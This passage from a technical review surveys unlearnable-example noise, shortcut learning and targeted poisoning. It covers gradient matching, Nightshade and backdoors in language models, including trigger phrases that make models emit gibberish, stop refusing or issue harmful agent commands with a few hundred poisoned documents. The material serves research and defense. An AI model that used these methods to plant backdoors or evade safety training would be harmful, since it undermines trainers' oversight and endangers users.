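So pretraining alone doesn't make image protection impossible. But BAIT reintroduces the weakness of class-wise noise, which is that a suspicious trainer can look for the shared pattern, and its main experiments add the noise to every training image. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* identifies the need to protect every image as the most important shortcoming of existing methods, along with the lack of any formal guarantee. That criticism is slightly too strong, given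 the results for the protected birds and faces, but it is right for an owner who contributes a few photographs to a class that many others also contribute to.

According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, as of August 2026 researchers had tested most protective noise for images only against trainers who make no special effort to remove it. They had rarely tested it beyond standard benchmarks.

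## Shortcuts and why a model stops at them

A model trained on photographs with protective noise learns to classify them by the noise instead of by what they show. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise both cause this through optimisation against a surrogate model. A data owner can also cause it directly by planting a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or useless in real data.

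Shortcuts also arise by accident. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, and image classifiers trained on such photographs have failed to recognise cows elsewhere. In text, language models have used the word "not" as a shortcut to predict a negative label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treated many such failures as symptoms of one underlying problem.

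A genuine feature, such as the shape of a cow's head, predicts the label in both the training data and new photographs. Random noise predicts it in neither, and a shortcut predicts it only in the training data. The same meaningless pattern, such as one of the random patterns described earlier, can be noise or a shortcut depending on how the owner applies it. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 90% when every image has its own random pattern and about 10% when all images of a class share one.

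*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and defines one by comparing features with each other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compares features by predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In that paper, a shortcut is more available than the genuine feature but less predictive, so the training data still contain some evidence against relying on it. A protective shortcut is usually both more available and more predictive. Every protected cat photograph carries the cat pattern, while some cats are hard to recognise, so a model loses no accuracy on a fully protected training set by relying on the pattern.

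### The test for linear separability

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked whether the different kinds of protective noise have something in common. They took the noise on its own, without the photographs, and gave each piece of noise the label of the photograph it belonged to. Then they fitted a linear classifier, which has one weight vector $w_k$ per class and picks the class with the highest score. The noise is linearly separable if some choice of weights gets every piece right:

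$$w_{y_i} \cdot \delta_i > w_k \cdot \delta_i \quad \text{for every wrong class } k$$

The linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of the training examples on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. It fitted 100% on error-minimising noise, class-targeted error-maximising noise and the noise from two other methods, and 91.5% on plain error-maximising noise.

These are training accuracies, and a flexible enough model can fit any data. But a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs cannot memorise 50,000 arbitrary patterns, so the noise must contain some simple regularity for each class, even though the owner computed a separate pattern for every image. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the regularity came from the surrogate's ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear. Surrogates with smoother units produced noise that was just as separable.

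### Noise made without a surrogate

If simple class patterns do the work, an owner should be able to make them up without any optimisation. Yu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. Assign each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each of the point's 25 coordinates into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, arrange the patches in a grid, and crop the grid to the size of the image.
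4. Scale the pattern down until it is faint, and add it to the photograph.

Generating the made-up patterns takes less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about an hour on a graphics processor for error-minimising noise, and doesn't use the photographs' content. ResNet-18 reached 13.54% accuracy, against 94.69% on clean data. That is lower than with error-minimising noise but higher than with error-maximising noise. On a hundred ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. In the WebFace test, the network recognised the protected people only 13.6% of the time.

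A control experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that they slightly overstate their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for protection. When they skipped the patches and gave every pixel its own coordinate, the noise was still separable, but a model trained with the usual random cropping and flipping kept a high test accuracy. So the pattern also has to survive the trainer's routine processing.

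Owners can plant a shortcut by blurring images instead of adding a fixed pattern to them. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs every image slightly, with a different random blur for each class. For CIFAR-10, each blur is a 3-by-3 grid of weights, with one weight set to 1 and the others drawn at random between 0 and 0.3. After training on the blurred images, ResNet-18 scored 18.48% on clean test images. When every class had the same blur, accuracy was 90.47%, so blurring alone did little harm.

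Two more tests showed what the model had learned. It scored 99.91% on test images that carried the blur of their own class, and 2.53% when Sadasivan and colleagues gave each class the blur of another. (Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, recovered much of the lost accuracy by sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies.)

Autoregressive noise hides the shortcut in the relation between neighbouring pixels. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers and then compute every further value from the eight earlier values in a 3-by-3 window:

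$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}$$

Each class has a separate set of coefficients $\beta$ for each colour. Because the starting numbers are random, no two images get the same noise. But a small filter made of the eight coefficients and a $-1$ gives exactly zero everywhere on noise from its own class, and convolutional networks are built from filters of this kind. ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reusing the same ten sets of coefficients on two other ten-class datasets gave accuracies of 6.77% and 11.65%.

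### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A network has millions of parameters and could learn both the photograph and an easier pattern, so it is not obvious that the easier pattern should make it ignore the photograph.

Networks tend to learn only the simplest features that solve the task, even when more robust but more complex ones are present. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, call this simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case, in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied exclusively on the simple feature, and randomising the complex ones did not change their predictions.

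More data can sometimes overcome the bias toward simple rules. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. A network moves from a shortcut to a complex feature once there are enough examples that reducing errors outweighs the added complexity. If this account is right, more protected data shouldn't help a trainer, because a shortcut that is always correct leaves no errors to reduce.

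Gradient starvation is one reason a model stops at a shortcut. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once a model confidently gets an example right using one feature, that example barely changes the parameters, so the model learns little about other features from it.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal version. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

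$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one, meaning that strengthening the first makes the network less responsive to the second. The proof relies on fairly restrictive assumptions: two classes, cross-entropy loss, features whose learning is coupled, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a small change to the data can lead a network to rely on a shortcut. A small network learned a curved boundary between two groups of points in the plane, using both coordinates. After a slight shift made the groups separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

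### An example with two features

Take two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A genuine feature $x_g$ has size 1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. A shortcut $x_s$ has size 3 and always agrees with it. The model adds them up with weights, $z = w_g x_g + w_s x_s$, and gives the correct label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-yz})$. With step size 1, each training step raises a weight by the average of

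$$(1-p)\, y\, x$$

over the training data, where $x$ is the feature that the weight belongs to. Below, "gradient" means this average.

Both weights start at zero, so $p = 0.5$ for every example. The gradient is $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4$ for the genuine feature and $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for the shortcut. After one step the weights are 0.4 and 1.5.

The shortcut now contributes $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ to the score in favour of the correct label, and the genuine feature adds or subtracts 0.4. For the 90% of examples where the two agree, the total is 4.9 and $1-p$ is 0.0074. For the other 10%, the total is 4.1 and $1-p$ is 0.0163. The genuine feature's new gradient is

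$$0.9 \times 0.0074 - 0.1 \times 0.0163 \approx 0.005$$

which is an eightieth of what it was one step earlier. Without the shortcut, it would have been 0.30.

Without the shortcut, training would continue until the weight reached $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the model's confidence matches the feature's true reliability of 90%. With the shortcut, the weight reaches only about 0.64 after another thousand steps, and even unlimited training would take it only to about 1.1.

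### Starvation alone does not ruin accuracy

Clean test data doesn't contain the shortcut, so after one step the model's score depends only on its weight of 0.4 on the genuine feature. That weight has the right sign, so the score is positive whenever the genuine feature is positive. The model is therefore right 90% of the time, as it would be with the fully trained weight of 2.2.

Real linear classifiers behave much like this. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 and got 39.13% accuracy with clean images and 32.09% with error-minimising noise. ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. With a new noise they designed, the linear classifier still reached 36.60%, while ResNet-18 dropped to 9.95%. If the damage came only from a linear shortcut crowding out other features, we would expect the linear classifier to lose at least as much accuracy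 as the deep network.

Something else must therefore drown out the small weight. One candidate is the rest of the network. Its parameters start at random values, and those that training has barely changed add a contribution to the score that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose this contribution is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If $\Phi(w)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $w$, then

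$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,\Phi(w_g) + 0.1\,\Phi(-w_g)$$

This gives 62% for the weight of 0.4, 69% for the weight of 0.64 reached after the thousand extra steps, and 89% for the weight of 2.2, where chance is 50%. The shortcut's large weight could add a similar disturbance, because it multiplies the small variation among clean photographs in the direction of the planted pattern.

The figures in this example illustrate a mechanism and don't predict the accuracy of any real network. The standard deviation of 1 is arbitrary, and the single large step stands in for thousands of small ones. More importantly, the model is given the genuine feature ready-made, whereas a deep network first has to learn to compute something like "ear" or "wing" from pixels. Starvation presumably interrupts that learning too, which would help explain why deep networks lose so much more than linear ones.

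The example explains two of the earlier results on image noise. A fairly small share of clean data is enough for a model to learn despite the noise, because clean examples have no shortcut and stay hard until the model learns the genuine feature. If a fifth of the examples are clean, the genuine feature's second gradient is 0.07 instead of 0.005, and 86% of it comes from the clean examples. The noise has less effect on pretrained models because they start with well-developed features, as if the weight were already near 2.2.

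Liu and colleagues studied mixtures of clean and protected data in real networks, using noise designed with only a linear surrogate. The average gradients from the clean and protected parts were nearly perpendicular, so a step that lowered the loss on one part hardly affected the other. Adding 45,000 protected images improved accuracy about as much as adding fewer than 5,000 clean ones.

### Effective noise that is not linearly separable

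Yu and colleagues tested four methods, which did not include autoregressive noise. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with more kinds of noise. A linear classifier fitted nearly 100% of almost every kind but only 39.58% of the autoregressive noise, less than the 53.88% it fitted of clean photographs. Yet ResNet-18 reached only 13.77% accuracy when trained on data with autoregressive noise in the same study.

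Protective noise probably has to be simple for the kind of network that trains on it, but it does not have to be linearly separable. A small convolutional network separates autoregressive noise perfectly, and most image classifiers are convolutional.

Separability is also a poor predictor of which noise works best. Across nine methods, Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between how separable the noise was and how much it reduced accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. They propose a different measure, the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for protected ones, which is how much can be learned about one set of features from the other. The drop in mutual information had a correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy.

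That fits much better, but it describes the damage more than its cause. A network that has learned to encode the noise will naturally produce different features when the noise is missing.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a network relies on the noise. They added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and counted how often the network predicted the label that belonged to the noise. It did so 99.52% of the time with autoregressive noise and 96.36% with their own noise, but only 17.97% with robust error-minimising noise, even though that noise also protects the data. Robust error-minimising noise apparently works only in combination with the image it was made for, which doesn't fit the idea that the noise is a simple label tag.

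### Networks still learn usable features from protected data

If the genuine features are weak but present, a trainer might be able to recover them. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images and saved a copy after every pass through the data. They then replaced the last layer of each copy and trained the new layer on 5,000 clean images, keeping the other layers frozen. Since the frozen layers had been trained only on protected images, a high score would mean that they had learned something useful from those images. The same procedure gave a baseline of 35.97% when the frozen layers were random and untrained.

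After training on images with error-maximising noise, the best copy reached 69.99%, although the original network had scored below chance. This makes sense because the new last layer only has to connect the features in that noise with the right labels. The best copies reached 66.79% with class-wise random noise and 58.73% with autoregressive noise. In both cases, the useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated.

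Error-minimising noise did far more damage to the frozen layers. The best copy reached 39.56% with the sample-wise version and 34.09% with the class-wise version, which is worse than the untrained network. Six of the eleven kinds of noise left features at least ten points better than the baseline.

This is not much use for stealing data, because a trainer who has 5,000 clean images can train an ordinary network on them alone and reach about 81% accuracy, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in their work on autoregressive noise. The reported scores also come from the best of many saved copies of the model. But the experiment is a useful test of whether the data is really "unlearnable". An owner concerned about privacy wants the model to contain no usable information about the photographs, and a low test score does not establish that.

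### Removing class-wise patterns by projection

A pattern that a linear classifier can find is also one that a trainer can delete. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do this in three steps, which they call orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the protected images for a short time. Its ten weight vectors, one per class, come out looking like the planted patterns.
2. Find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the same directions, and put them in the columns of a matrix $Q$.
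3. Remove those directions from every image $x$, and train the real network on the result:

$$x_{\text{recovered}} = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

For CIFAR-10, this removes 10 of an image's 3,072 dimensions. In the two-feature example, it would delete the shortcut and let the model train normally on the genuine feature. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

| Training images | Without projection | With projection |
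|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.75 | 87.99 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| Robust error-minimising | 26.86 | 25.83 |
| Error-maximising (class-targeted) | 7.96 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 13.03 |

Projection removes class-wise noise almost completely, including the class-wise error-minimising noise that had damaged the network's features most, and takes little more computation than ordinary training. It barely helps against autoregressive, error-maximising and robust error-minimising noise. The last two are linearly separable on their own, but the trainer only has photographs with the noise already added, and the linear classifier mostly picks up ordinary image content from these.

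Subtracting each class's average image from its training images does not work, and left accuracy at about 13%. The subtraction requires the label, which is unknown for a new image, so the trainer can't treat test images the same way.

Projection can reduce accuracy when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100 it removes a hundred dimensions, and with clean images it lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%, because the linear classifier had learned genuine features and the projection deleted them. It raised accuracy from 1.30% to 51.23% with class-wise random noise, and from 1.72% to 41.83% with class-wise error-minimising noise. A trainer who applies projection to every dataset without first checking for a planted pattern would therefore damage a lot of unprotected data.

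## Targeted poisoning of chosen concepts

Protective noise and planted shortcuts lower a model's accuracy across a whole task. Targeted poisoning also alters training data, but it makes the model go wrong on one chosen input, concept or trigger while the model works normally elsewhere. The poisoner can have any of three aims:

- The model misclassifies one particular input, such as a single photograph of an otter that nobody has altered.
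- The model gets a whole concept wrong, for example by drawing a cat whenever a user asks for a dog.
- The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in its input, and then does something the poisoner chose. Researchers call this a backdoor.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses an older distinction between integrity attacks, which plant a specific error in a working model, and availability attacks, which lower a model's accuracy in general, as unlearnable data does. A trainer with a clean test set can detect an availability attack from low test accuracy, but an error planted on one photograph leaves test accuracy unchanged.

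### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues study a poisoner who wants a model to label a certain otter photograph "dog". The poisoner may only make faint changes to a small number of dog photographs, which keep their correct labels. The otter photograph never enters the training set, so the poisoner can't simply add it with the wrong label.

To find the changes that would make the fully trained model err, the poisoner would have to trace the effect of every pixel through an entire training run, which takes far too much computation for a deep network. Geiping and colleagues imitate the individual training steps instead. If the mislabelled otter were in the training set, its gradient would push the parameters towards the error at every step. The researchers therefore alter the dog photographs until the combined gradient of those photographs points in the same direction.

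Let $x^t$ be the otter photograph and $y^{\text{adv}}$ the chosen wrong label. The altered photographs are $x_i + \delta_i$, with their true labels $y_i$. The two gradients are

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x^t),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

and the poisoner adjusts the $\delta_i$, within a pixel limit, to minimise

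$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula leaves out the gradients' lengths because these change so much during training that no fixed set of photographs could match them at every stage.

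Geiping and colleagues prove that matching the gradient's direction is enough if the training steps are small and the cosine between $g_t$ and the full training gradient stays above some positive value. Training on the poisoned set then also drives the model towards a low loss on the mislabelled otter. The cosine has to stay positive throughout training, but the poisoner optimises it for only one set of parameters, taken from an already trained network. In the paper's tests on ResNet-18, the cosine stayed positive when the network trained on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase of training on clean data.

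A small share of the data can suffice because the training gradient is an average over all examples. Suppose that a share $s$ of them is poisoned, that each poisoned example pulls the otter towards "dog" with average strength $a$, and that each clean example pulls it away with average strength $c$. The poison wins if

$$s\,a > (1-s)\,c$$

With one example in a thousand poisoned, $a$ has to be 999 times as large as $c$. This ratio is easier to reach than it sounds because most clean photographs have nothing to do with this otter, so their pulls are weak and partly cancel, while the poisoned photographs all pull the same way. Protective noise is harder to make effective, since it has to outweigh clean photographs across every class at once.

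Geiping and colleagues altered about 640 ImageNet training images, or 0.05% of the set. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale. A ResNet-18 newly trained on the altered set made the error they had chosen 80% of the time. Computing the changes took less than four hours on a GPU.

The method works less reliably against models other than the one used to compute the changes. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with 1% of the images altered, changes computed on ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18 and 8% against VGG11. Computing the changes on several architectures raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

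### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets whole concepts in text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which learn from captioned pictures. Its simplest poison pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. This worked but required 500 to 1,000 such pairs per concept, and a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the pairs.

Nightshade hides the mismatch. It starts from a real photograph $x$ of a dog, with a caption that fits, and a picture $x^a$ of a cat. It then looks for a faint change $\delta$ that brings the photograph's features close to those of the cat:

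$$\min_{\delta} \; \|F(x + \delta) - F(x^a)\|^2 \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ too small to notice}$$

Here $F$ is the part of a text-to-image model that turns a picture into features. A person still sees a dog, but the trainer's model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Error-maximising noise misleads a classifier in much the same way. Ordinary dog pictures differ in pose, setting and caption wording, so the parameter changes they cause partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues choose poisoned examples that resemble each other as much as possible, so their effects add up.

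About 100 poisoned images were enough to corrupt a concept in each of four models. SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, drew something other than the requested concept 85% of the time after an update with 100 poisoned images, and 96% of the time after an update with 200.

Such small numbers can work because even a huge dataset contains few examples of most concepts. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. The poisoned images only have to outweigh the influence of clean images of the targeted concept and closely related ones. For a model trained from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned images needed stayed at about 2% of the number of these clean images as that number grew.

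The three pretrained models in the study were poisoned during an update with only 100,000 new images. The word "dog" appears with about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic images, so an update of that size would contain around 100 clean dog pictures. By the 2% rule, poisoning a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take far more images. Dragons and related concepts account for about 620,000 of the dataset's images, and 2% of that is more than 12,000. This extrapolates far beyond what Shan and colleagues tested, but it suggests that one artist's hundred pictures can corrupt a common concept only in a fairly small training run or update.

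The damage spreads to untargeted concepts, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows how often the poisoned SDXL drew the wrong thing, by the distance between the requested concept and the poisoned one in the model's text embeddings. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
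| 0 (the concept itself) | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the request did not mention fantasy.

Poisoning enough concepts breaks the whole model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, SDXL's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, worsened from 15.0 to 39.6 (random noise scores 49.4). The 25,000 poisoned images were mixed with 100,000 clean ones and made up a fifth of the data used to update the model, so general damage again requires a large share of the data.

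Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade as a deterrent. They argue that companies have more reason to respect opt-outs or pay for licences if scraped pictures might wreck a model. Artists liked the idea, and downloads reached 250,000 in the first five days. The deterrent depends on how much it costs trainers to remove the noise, and it protects artists as a group more than any single picture. The experiments measure the damage to a concept, so they don't show how much a model still learns from an altered picture, such as its composition.

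### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to measure the poison in a language model's training data as a share of the total, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, more than almost any outsider could get into the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

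They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

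The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for random text. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

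Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed.

Nightshade needed more poison as the clean data grew, but the trigger attack did not. This is probably because every clean picture of a dog contradicts Nightshade's poison, whereas ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text would not teach the model a different response to it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

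The study has clear limits. Producing gibberish and switching from English to German, which the team tested in a smaller pretraining experiment, are both very simple behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours.

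### Later tests of the number

Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent, a language model that can operate software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a backdoor worked reliably with 23 examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 in a 7-billion-parameter one, though it based this on only a few runs. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one simple behaviour and one training recipe.

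Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make the models issue a harmful command when triggered, and then turned each into an agent using only clean data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Across these three sizes, larger models were more vulnerable.

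Hu and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of poison with the weaker trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had worked for gibberish, the largest model issued the command on just 1.4% of prompts in a single run. This suggests that 250 documents would be far too few for a complex behaviour. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

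In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) stress that a handful of poisoned documents matter only if they survive crawling, text extraction and filtering to reach the training set. They built a method for measuring how much poisoned content survives.

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data may even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, all the poisoned examples shared a distinctive prompt. A model fine-tuned on these alone gave misaligned answers under that prompt about 7% of the time, close to the rate before fine-tuning. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

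Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to associate the bad behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so the distinctive prompt becomes the best predictor of it. The team used small models and purpose-built datasets, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

General damage to a language model follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. They found roughly

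$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. With $a = 1$, for instance, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth also cuts the damage to a tenth. Someone who wants to make a model worse overall therefore needs a substantial share of its training data, and Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares than studies of backdoors do.

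### Poisoned text can still teach a model

A backdoor does not stop a model from learning the rest of a text, so the result with 250 documents does not show that an author could protect a book by adding a small amount of poison. The backdoor is one more thing for the model to learn, and it works because the model learns from the poisoned documents. An author who hid a trigger in a chemistry textbook would probably get a model that knows the chemistry and also reacts to the trigger. The trainer's retained gain would be close to 100%.

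The poisoned models work normally without their triggers. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison. Souly and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with poisoned examples barely changed general ability. These benchmarks mainly reflect the clean text that made up nearly all of the training data, so they don't directly measure what the models learned from the poisoned documents. But the scores show no sign that the poison interfered with learning in general, which is expected because backdoors are designed to leave ordinary performance unchanged.

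A hidden trigger could serve as a watermark, but it would not keep the trainer from benefiting from the text. To show that a text is unlearnable, an experiment has to test the trained model on the text's content, such as the chemistry in a textbook. A trigger's success rate does not measure how well the model learned that content, no matter how few documents the trigger required.

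## How trainers remove protective noise from images

Images are probably the easiest data to protect with hidden changes, because an owner can shift every pixel value slightly without anyone noticing. But most of the accuracy figures so far come from trainers who used the protected images without altering them. A trainer who gets 20% accuracy from a scraped collection will suspect the data and try something else. Text has much less room for hidden changes, so a text protection that hasn't been tested against similar countermeasures deserves little trust.

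In *APBench*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the main countermeasures under one training recipe. They added one of nine kinds of protective noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, applied a countermeasure, and measured ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images. Ordinary training on clean images gave 94.32%. The table shows six of the nine kinds of noise.

| Noise | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG | Strong augmentation | Purification | Adversarial training |
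|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 20.78 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 | 75.62 | 82.51 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 92.43 | 82.42 | 77.46 |
| Error-maximising (class-targeted) | 6.27 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.05 | 87.75 | 79.92 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 13.06 | 64.70 | 80.14 | 92.83 | 76.90 | 81.38 |
| Autoregressive | 11.74 | 35.17 | 84.75 | 90.12 | 88.60 | 81.15 |
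| One-pixel | 14.69 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 77.99 | 66.16 | 14.95 |

(One-pixel noise changes a single pixel in each image, but may change it a lot.)

For each of the nine kinds of noise, at least one countermeasure worked well. The best countermeasure for one-pixel noise restored 81% of the possible gain over chance, and the best for each of the other eight restored at least 91%. No countermeasure was best against every kind, but a trainer with a few hundred clean test images can try them all and keep whichever scores highest.

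### Adversarial training

Adversarial training works because any feature that the trainer's added noise can overturn becomes unreliable, so the model has to learn sturdier ones.

How much noise the trainer needs to add depends on the protection. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, trainer noise limited to 1 on the 255-point scale was enough to overcome class-targeted error-maximising noise. The model reached 92.16% accuracy, compared with 93.74% when trained the same way on clean images. Error-minimising noise held accuracy to 22.08% at that limit and failed only at a limit of 3, where accuracy reached 87.71%.

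On a hundred ImageNet classes, adversarial training at a limit of 1, the mildest setting, was enough to overcome both kinds of noise. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 1.26% under ordinary training and 74.88% under adversarial training. Clean images gave 80.66% and 76.20% respectively. The trainer therefore ended about six points below ordinary training on clean images, and most of that loss came from adversarial training itself.

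Robust error-minimising noise also fails when the trainer's limit is as large as the owner's, as expected from the earlier argument about the two limits. When Qin and colleagues set both limits to 8, the model reached 77.46% accuracy.

Adversarial training has almost no effect on one-pixel noise. The trainer adds worst-case noise that changes every pixel a little, so the model doesn't learn to ignore a single pixel that changes a lot.

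### Greyscale and JPEG compression

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that trainers can often use simple compression instead. It reports that twelve kinds of protective noise, all leading methods at the time, were vulnerable to compression.

Converting a photograph to greyscale merges the three colour values of each pixel into one, so noise that raises red and lowers blue largely cancels out. JPEG compression removes fine-grained noise along with fine detail. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns and stores the fine ones crudely or not at all.

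Converting images to greyscale restores nearly all of the accuracy lost to error-minimising noise but almost none of the accuracy lost to error-maximising noise. JPEG compression works well against error-maximising noise. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes the difference to how long the data owner trains the surrogate model used to generate the noise. A briefly trained surrogate, as in the error-minimising method, produces smooth, coloured noise, while a fully trained one produces fine-grained noise.

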